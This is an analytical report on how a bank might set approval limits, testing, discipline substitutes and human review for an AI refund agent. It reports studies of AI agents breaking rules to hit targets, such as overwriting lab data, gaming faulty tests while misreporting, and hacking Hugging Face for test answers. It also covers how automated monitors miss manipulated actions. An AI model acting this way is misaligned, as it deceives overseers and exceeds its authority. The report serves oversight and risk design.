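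Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a private benchmark that includes human resources work at a bank. A task counts as reliably solved only if the agent gets it right in all five attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would reliably solve about 59% of tasks. The benchmark also checks whether the agent left the systems it used in the right state. A bank needs the same check, because an agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having entered it.

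Epoch AI, a research group, has compared newer models with the standard it expects of its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

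The next round, in November, included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, no model met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so a bank choosing between them by their general scores would have missed that difference.

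Deciding a refund is a narrower job than planning research, and Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks. So the Epoch results don't show that these models would be bad refund clerks. But one of the October mistakes could easily happen in a bank. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a setting so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. If a refund agent's account search fails, it might similarly conclude that the customer never paid the charge.

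Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. That is reliable enough to automate part of the job if somebody looks at the chart before using it, but not to issue refunds that nobody else checks.

Poor results can go out of date quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found Claude Fable 5's work on a set of freelance projects at least as good as a paid professional's 15.8% of the time. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out. Better software around the models may account for some of the gain. A bank that rejected an agent last year should therefore test a new one rather than rely on the old result.

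### What happens to the record when the model changes

A clerk returning from holiday is the same person, so the bank keeps the clerk's limit and record. A new model is more like an entirely new staff. It may make fewer mistakes overall and still get claims wrong that the old one decided correctly. The 3/n calculation applies only to the version that was tested.

Such changes are frequent. Newer versions of both leading models came out between Epoch's October and November rounds. A bank doesn't have to adopt each new version, but it needs a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice. Giving the agent new tools or editing its instructions can also invalidate its record.

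The old record still has some value if the bank runs both versions on the same claims. Each error the new version makes is either one the old version also made or a new error on a claim the old version got right, so the new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of new errors. If the two versions decide 3,000 independent claims and differ on 40, employees only have to read those 40. If the new version is right on all of them, its error rate is at most about 0.1 percentage points above the old one's.

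US regulators leave most of these choices to the bank. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test, approve and monitor their models. The new guidance, in the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software, which would include a program that blocks refunds above £5,000. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

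In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new term for AI, adopted following an executive order. In a footnote, the OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to the models the April guidance covers. Under the framework, risk depends on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts text.

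The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says a bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank still has to decide how many cases without errors are enough to show competence.

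### A promotion and demotion rule for the refund agent

The invented bank could begin by separating two kinds of error. A serious error is paying a claim that has no basis, such as one for a charge the bank has already refunded, or obeying an instruction hidden in a customer's letter. An ordinary error is any other wrong decision, including refusing a valid claim. The bank wants the agent to make serious errors in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and requires it to make ordinary errors less often than the clerks, who get about 2% of cases wrong.

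| Stage | What the agent may do | What it needs to move up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed claims | Nothing with live claims | 3,000 claims, half of them above £1,000, with no serious errors and at most 20 ordinary errors in each half |
| Side by side | Recommend a decision on each live claim, while clerks decide without seeing it | The right answer in at least 165 of 300 disagreements, drawn at random from 20 working days |
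| £500 limit | Approve up to £500 and recommend decisions on larger claims | 3,000 live decisions that meet the same standard as the closed claims |
| £5,000 limit | Approve as much per refund as a clerk, within the caps on totals | |

If the agent had the clerks' 2% error rate, the bank would expect 30 ordinary errors in 1,500 claims, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be below 5%. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 92% chance of meeting this standard in each half.

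The bank may not know the clerks' error rate, but the side-by-side stage also works without it. When a clerk and the agent agree, either both are right or both are wrong, so those claims don't affect which of them makes fewer errors. Employees only need to decide who was right when the two disagree, without knowing which answer came from the agent. If the agent is no better than the clerks, it has less than a 5% chance of being right in at least 165 of the 300 disagreements.

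The ban on serious errors is the hardest part of the test. Even an agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 cases has about a 26% chance of failing each test of 3,000. The bank could extend the test to 4,750 cases after a single error, but should plan for this in advance because a second chance makes it somewhat easier for a bad agent to pass. If an agent fails outright and the bank changes the agent's instructions, the next test needs new claims. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a serious error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one, but about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

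Once the agent has the £5,000 limit, employees read 50 of its decisions a day, chosen at random, which comes to 1,000 every 20 working days and takes about two clerks working full time. The files they already read under the repetition limit can count toward the 50 only if the bank corrects for frequently used reason codes triggering more of those checks.

The agent's approval limit drops back to £500 if the 1,000 files contain 28 or more ordinary errors. An agent with a 3% error rate would reach that number in about two periods out of three, one as good as the clerks in about one out of 20, and one with a 1% error rate almost never.

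A single serious error stops the agent from approving claims under that reason code until somebody has found the cause. The agent also loses its £5,000 limit if checks find three serious errors in 1,000 files. If its serious error rate has risen to 0.5%, there is about an 88% chance that the checks will find at least three, but by then the agent will have made around 100, most of them in files that nobody read. The bank still needs the caps on totals to limit losses from those errors.

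A new model has to go through the process again, starting with closed claims, while the old version keeps its limit. The full process takes about 250 days of staff time, roughly what one clerk works in a year, and most of that is spent establishing the right answers for 6,000 claims. Comparing the two versions reduces that work, but a bank that switched to every new release would hardly ever have an agent with a £5,000 limit. It would probably do better to keep a tested version for a year and switch early only if the new one is much better on the bank's own claims.

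## Whether it matters that an agent cannot be punished

At the invented bank, an agent that makes too many serious errors has its approval limit cut to £500. A clerk with a similar record might be fired, and a clerk who had sent the money to a friend could go to prison, but the agent has no job or freedom to lose. Supporters of equal limits point out that disciplining a clerk doesn't recover the money, though the threat of punishment may reduce how often money goes missing. A bank that can't use that threat may need something in its place.

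When bank clerks can approve refunds alone, discipline deters theft and encourages them to check claims carefully. It also removes clerks who turn out to be unsuitable, and gives supervisors and wronged customers somebody to hold to account.

### What staff stand to lose

Most penalties come from the employer, which can warn clerks, lower their limits, withhold their bonuses or dismiss them. In the United States, federal bank regulators can go further and ban a person from the industry for misconduct that caused a loss or brought a personal gain, if it also involved dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

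The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016. According to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime was a response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis and is meant to make senior decision-makers accountable for their actions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, can fine or ban a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care, also apply to most other employees.

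### When misconduct pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, misconduct pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is what the penalty would cost the offender.

Suppose a clerk is considering a false refund to a friend. If the chance of detection is 10%, and dismissal and prosecution would cost the clerk £60,000, the expected penalty is £6,000. That is more than the gain from a £5,000 refund, but a £9,000 refund would be worth stealing unless the bank raised the chance of detection to at least 15%. The clerk's £5,000 limit therefore keeps the gain from a theft below the expected penalty, as well as limiting the cost of an honest mistake.

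For an agent, F is zero, so any gain would make theft worthwhile. But its private gain is also zero, because it has nothing to spend the money on. The bank therefore doesn't need a lower limit to stop the agent from stealing for itself.

An employee who can edit the agent's instructions could still gain by having it approve claims from a list of friends' accounts, up to £350,000 a day under the schedule described earlier. That is far more than the £60,000 penalty, so the employee might steal even if certain to be caught, although stealing that much would bring a heavier sentence. The bank could apply maker-checker to any change in the instructions. A lower cumulative cap would also reduce the possible gain, while a lower limit per refund would mostly make the thief use more accounts.

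### Breaking rules without private gain

An agent may also break rules to reach an assigned goal. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was looking for solutions to the test it was taking. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the common claim that the agent "went rogue", because on the available evidence it was still pursuing its assigned objective.

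In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in 40 simulated jobs, four of them in finance. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that gave it a reason to break them. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. An agent running on MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with invented ones.

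Across 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. When Li and colleagues had the models judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 that had broken rules rated at least 82% of their violations as unethical. The benchmark is a stress test, so these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But a newer model can do worse on it than the one it replaces, as the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.1 and 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

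Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task was accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated by changing their solutions to pass the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of its attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of its 103 reports on the attempts in which it cheated. Yet it had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about similar situations, so a bank can't rely on asking an agent what it would do.

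After Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, seven models made 280 further attempts without cheating. This suggests that much of the earlier cheating came from unclear priorities.

A bank could create the same conflict by telling its refund agent to follow the policy and also to close 95% of complaints on the day they arrive. The agent might then pay £300 claims that have no supporting evidence, and the £5,000 limit would not stop these payments. In Becker's model, meeting the target is the gain from breaking the policy. The bank can't deter the agent with a penalty, but it can drop the target, or tell the agent to refer unsupported claims even if that means missing the target.

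Penalties don't reliably prevent misconduct by people either. In 2016 Wells Fargo disclosed that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years in connection with accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Staff had opened them to meet sales targets. Some feared losing their jobs if they fell short, so the threat of dismissal gave them a reason to open the accounts as well as a reason not to. In 2020 the OCC banned the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from the industry, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million.

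### Threats, fines and auditors in a prompt

A bank could try to imitate punishment by writing threats into the agent's instructions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They had five models answer 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, under nine versions of the prompt. Some versions included threats to punch the model, report it to human resources or shut it down, and others included offers of a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars.

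Threatening or tipping the models had no meaningful overall effect. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, but nobody could predict which questions would change. The shutdown threat, written as an email, made two Gemini models worse at engineering because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and exam questions measure ability rather than willingness to follow rules.

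Ozer and Nti's results bear more directly on rule-breaking. The three models that cheated in their main experiment did so in 67% of attempts when threatened with shutdown and 68% without the threat. Criticism for repeated failure raised the rate to 86%. A note that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75%, and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but had no clear effect on the other three models that cheated. The planned tests of pressure and of the auditor note were inconclusive, and these model-by-model comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that an agent may sometimes respond to a higher chance of detection even when it has nothing to lose.

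Mentioning a penalty can also reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier for a company legally required to buy from one with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With a firmly worded rule and no mention of a fine, ten models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

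The company would have paid the fine, so these agents faced no penalty themselves. Some apparently treated the fine as a price and judged that breaking the rule would save the company money. A refund agent might reason the same way if its instructions set a penalty for each breach of policy, so a simple prohibition may work better.

### Removing an agent instead of punishing it

A bank can remove an agent much faster than a clerk, because it can withdraw access from every copy within seconds, without a notice period or a disciplinary hearing. But dismissing one of 40 clerks reduces the department's capacity by 2.5%, while switching off the agent could remove all of it. Managers might hesitate to switch it off on a busy morning, so the bank should keep the previous tested version ready to take over.

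Some legal scholars think agents should have something to lose as well. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that a competent agent pursuing a goal will avoid harmful acts if the penalty would set back that goal, whether or not it feels anything. They think holding only the owner liable isn't enough, because the owner can't watch every decision or know exactly what the agent is aiming at. They propose companies that people own and AI systems run. Fining such a company would leave its agents with less money and computing power to pursue their goals.

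For a refund department, this could mean giving the agent a budget and subtracting each wrong payment from it. An agent that cared about its budget might then refuse valid claims, unless the bank also deducted money for wrong refusals. DeBardeleben warns of a larger danger, that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

Punishment also needs a stable target. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials. This is less of a problem inside a bank, which issues the credentials itself. But an agent that starts each case afresh won't remember an earlier penalty, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on an agent's next act. To prevent a repeat, the bank has to change the agent's instructions, which it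 can do itself, or the model, which the supplier will often have to retrain.

### Who answers for a loss

If an agent sends a customer's refund to a thief, the customer needs somebody to repay the money. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape liability where the law requires proof of intention, because AI programs don't have intentions as people do. They propose that the law presume a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and hold the people and companies using it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Replacing a person with an AI agent shouldn't reduce the duty of care.

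Under that principle, the customer would have the same claim against the bank whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake. The bank might recover some of the loss from the agent's supplier if their contract allows it. But the same duty of care may require a lower approval limit for the agent if it is riskier than a clerk.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the manufacturer or operator of a machine that learns can't in principle predict what it will do, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for it. This is plausible for a single refund, since nobody at the bank could have known that the agent would misread a particular letter. But the bank can estimate how often the agent makes serious errors, and it chose how much the agent could approve before somebody checked. It can fairly be held responsible for that choice even if it couldn't foresee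 the individual mistake.

A company may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident and had kept the plant running.

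At the invented bank, the nearest human might be the employee who reads five files and restarts the agent after 100 approvals. If all five look fine and the agent then makes thousands of pounds of bad refunds, that employee would be easy to blame, despite having had no say in the limit, the instructions or the number of files to read.

### One owner for 1,000 decisions a day

To avoid this, a bank can name a human owner for the agent before anything goes wrong. The owner can't check every decision, because reading all 1,000 made each day would leave 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Even at the permitted serious error rate of 0.1%, the agent would make about 250 serious errors in a working year. No sensible bank would discipline the owner for each one.

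The head of a department with 40 clerks already answers for 1,000 decisions a day without reading most of them. The head is accountable for training, staffing and supervision, and each clerk can answer for their own mistakes. If an agent replaces the clerks, no one can answer for the individual decision, but the agent's owner can still answer for how the bank tests, limits and monitors it.

In the late-fee example, the head of department renewed the agent's authority after a test that couldn't reveal the misreading. The bank could fairly ask why nobody had included a customer who simply forgot to pay, but it would be unfair to blame the head if the supplier had changed the model without telling the bank. To be more than someone for the bank to blame, an owner therefore needs the power to stop the agent, lower its caps and delay an update, as well as enough time and information to use that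 power.

British rules take a similar approach at a higher level of the bank. Senior managers must show that they understand and control the risks in their area, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Some firms and others told the FCA that holding managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand was unduly burdensome, but the regulator thought it fair to expect a reasonable level of understanding. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much understanding it expects.

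### What should affect the size of the limit

For each function of discipline, the bank has at least a partial substitute, but these don't all affect the agent's approval limit:

| What discipline does | Substitute for an agent | Effect on limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deters theft | A second employee approves changes to the agent's instructions | Lower caps on totals if one employee could misuse the agent |
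| Encourages care | Clear priorities, tests under pressure and retraining | A lower limit per refund for kinds of claim that the tests don't cover |
| Removes unsuitable people | Withdrawing access, returning to an earlier version and cancelling unsent refunds | Lower caps on totals if removal is slow |
| Gives people someone to hold to account | A named owner, compensation from the bank and a contract with the supplier | None directly |

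Naming an owner for the agent or having a claim against the supplier settles who answers or pays for a mistake, but doesn't make the agent less likely to make one. A bank shouldn't raise the agent's limit just because it has named an owner. It might accept larger losses if the supplier has agreed to cover them, but only for mistakes that the contract includes.

Care is harder to assess. If the bank has measured the agent's error rate, that rate already includes the effect of not fearing dismissal, just as the clerks' rate includes the effect of fearing it. Cutting the agent's limit again because the bank can't punish it would count the same weakness twice.

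But the measured rate covers only the situations in the test. A clerk who worries about losing the job may ask a supervisor about a strange claim, even if no training covered it, whereas an agent might not. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, each of the 12 models followed the purchasing rule in at most 9% of trials when an employee pleaded an urgent deadline, the rule had softer wording and the prompt described weak enforcement. A bank that has tested its agent only on calm customers therefore has good reason to send urgent claims to a person until it has tested those too.

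## Whether people can review what lower limits send them

Having a person review a claim makes the decision safer only if that person notices what is wrong with it. Supporters of lower limits therefore need to show that the bank can staff the extra reviews and that the reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify the cost.

### The workload at different limits

No claim in the invented department exceeds £5,000, but suppose 20 a day still go to a person because they are unusual, for instance because no reason code fits. All 20 are for £1,000 or less. A £1,000 limit would add the 100 larger claims. At £125, the limit that would cut the agent's maximum exposure to that of one clerk, 700 of the 1,000 daily cases would become referrals. If a review takes eight minutes and reviewers work eight hours a day, the workload is:

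| Agent's limit | Referrals per day | Review time per day | Full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £5,000 | 20 | 2.7 hours | 0.3 |
| £1,000 | 120 | 16 hours | 2 |
| £125 | 700 | 93 hours | 11.7 |

Twelve reviewers would still be far fewer than 40 clerks, but they would be too few to investigate each claim from the beginning. A clerk spends about 19 minutes on a case, so 700 referrals would take 28 people at that pace. Reading the agent's summary is quicker, but the summary may leave out an important fact.

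If the bank has kept only five reviewers, they can either spend about three and a half minutes on each case or let the queue grow by 400 cases a day.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

e × s × L > c

where e is the share of referred cases that the agent gets wrong, s is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, L is the average loss from an error and c is the cost of a review, including the delay.

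Suppose reviewers cost £30 an hour, so an eight-minute review costs £4, and calls from customers waiting on the delayed claims add £1 per case. The 700 referred claims average £550, the agent gets 2% of them wrong, and each error would cost the bank the whole claim. Without review, errors would therefore cost an average of £11 per claim, so reviewers have to catch at least about 45% of them to cover the £5 cost of each review.

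| Share of errors caught | Losses prevented per day | Cost of review per day | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | £6,160 | £3,500 | £2,660 gain |
| 60% | £4,620 | £3,500 | £1,120 gain |
| 40% | £3,080 | £3,500 | £420 loss |
| 20% | £1,540 | £3,500 | £1,960 loss |
| 5% | £385 | £3,500 | £3,115 loss |

The table leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn. It also assumes that inattentive reviewers still take eight minutes. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds costs the bank less, but the customer has still waited in the queue.

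*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), which is 80% after eight minutes and 50% after three and a half. For this example, Lijo's formula for the best checking time gives about 14 minutes for an average claim above £1,000 and four minutes for an average smaller referral. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on every case therefore spends too little time on the large claims and too much on the small ones.

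In the same model, trusting the agent too much on the larger claims does more harm than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does checks too little, and the harm from missed errors, minus the time saved, is equivalent to losing 33.5 minutes per case. A reviewer who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes.

### How often people reject wrong advice from AI

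Recent experiments suggest that many people would miss the 45% mark. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting an AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Across more than 9,500 trials, the 1,372 participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

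Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. So they noticed some of the errors, but not many.

In another experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that the bonus and feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. In the refund example, a 42% rejection rate would still fall just short of breaking even. But the participants were solving puzzles and had no account records to check the answers against.

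One experiment did use bank staff. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, 705 of them from banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some from one that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

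Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased, according to Gaudeul and colleagues' abstract. They had only two applicants to choose from, so at that rate they were far from following the advice automatically. But a warning about the biased system didn't make people follow it less, which is a problem for a bank. Some participants also overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, so a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

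Some groups resist bad advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Both groups had practised the task, and on easy items they could probably see the right answer themselves. A refund reviewer is in a similar position if the screen shows the original charge next to the proposed refund.

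The design of that screen can also affect whether reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve a refund with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the bank should expect more bad refunds to get through.

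### What people approve when an agent asks all day

Programmers already review many requests from AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

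A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If a refund agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its decisions. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to give them a request they should refuse.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A refund reviewer with 60 cases a day would pass 50 before the end of the day.

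Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs. A bank employee who answers for a £4,900 refund would probably check more carefully. Still, the decline within a session suggests that long queues are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that, past a certain point, referring more cases let more errors through.

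Reviewers seem to look harder at requests that contain more. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many also avoid the small requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Supervisors at a bank with a £125 limit might similarly ask for a button that approves 50 refunds at once.

Reviewers' attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews.

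Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and couldn't rule this out.

### Losing the skill to check

In the first year, the reviewers would probably be former clerks who have decided thousands of refund claims themselves. If 20% of them leave each year, about half will remain after three years. Their replacements may never have decided a claim without seeing the agent's answer first.

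Routine work teaches clerks what an ordinary claim looks like, which helps them recognise a strange one. A low limit still sends people some ordinary claims, but if the agent has already written a recommendation, a reviewer can agree with it without working through the policy. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983, where automation took away the practice that operators needed when they had to step in.

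DIGIT reports that the FSB's final guidance lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. Some of the best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

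A bank can keep its staff in practice by having them decide some claims before they see the agent's recommendation. The employees who read 50 random decisions a day could review those claims this way, which would also prevent the agent's answer from influencing them.

### Testing the reviewers

Random sampling measures how often the agent errs, but it prevents few losses. Reading 50 of 1,000 cases before payment would catch at most about 5% of scattered errors. Sampling also doesn't measure how well people review the other referrals.

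The bank can plant test errors to measure how many bad claims its reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The refund department could put 100 invented bad claims among the 14,000 that its reviewers see in 20 working days, and block payment on them. If reviewers caught 80, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The test would take about 13 hours of reviewers' time.

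Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, because they would know some bad claims were coming. The bank should tell reviewers at once when they miss one, since immediate feedback was part of what doubled the rejection rate in Shaw and Nave's experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The test claims have to vary, or staff will learn to recognise them and check everything else less carefully.

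The FSB's June draft suggested that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and reward the quality of oversight decisions. Walter (2023), writing for the German research institute ZEW about the EU's AI law, went further and argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm. In the refund example, a catch rate below 45% would be a reason to redesign or stop the reviews rather than lower the agent's limit further.

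### An AI system as first checker

A second AI system can read every case without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so having an inattentive person review what the AI check let through would have stopped very few more.

The check did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested the check on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17%. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The check has two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the bad actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

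For a bank, the filter might be more useful than the full check, because people could do the second stage. Suppose the refund agent gets 20 of its 1,000 daily cases wrong and a filter has the same error rates as Anthropic's. The filter would refer about 102 cases, 19 of them wrong. Two reviewers could handle that many, and nearly one in five would be wrong, compared with one in 50 under the £125 limit. A real refund filter might do much worse, since a wrong refund often looks like a right one.

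In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A refund checker could make this mistake with a letter claiming that a supervisor has already agreed to £4,900. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its check so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A bank could do the same and give the checker the account records and the proposed payment. The checker would still need the customer's letter to judge many claims, so some risk of manipulation would remain.

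AI checkers can also rely too much on the work they review. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked the figures in short briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. So the bank shouldn't tell its checker that the refund agent is nearly always right. It should also use a different company's model, which is less likely to repeat the agent's misreadings.

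The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, in a draft, the FSB considered continuous human monitoring of agents impractical as their use spreads, and expected AI systems to take over part of the monitoring. Anthropic says its own check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Choosing a few cases well

Supporters of lower limits can answer that all this counts against long queues, not against human review. The break-even rule supports them if the bank chooses its referrals carefully. Suppose the agent gets 10% of the unusual cases wrong and 2% of the others. With reviews still costing £5 each, the 700 referrals divide as follows:

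| Referred claims | Average value | Share of errors reviewers must catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 unusual claims | £500 | 10% |
| 100 claims above £1,000 | £2,200 | 11% |
| 580 other claims above £125 | £267 | 94% |

Reviewing the first 120 cases would just about cover its cost even if reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Reviewing the other 580 at eight minutes each would lose money unless reviewers were nearly perfect, while a four-minute check would roughly break even. These assumptions support a £1,000 limit but not a £125 one. HIIG, a German research institute that studied consumer lending, similarly found human judgment indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

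People can also review the rules an agent proposes instead of individual payments. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud agent works on top of systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. Nobody could approve that many decisions, so the agent proposes detection rules and the fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the bank can't credit all of that to the agent or to the approvals.

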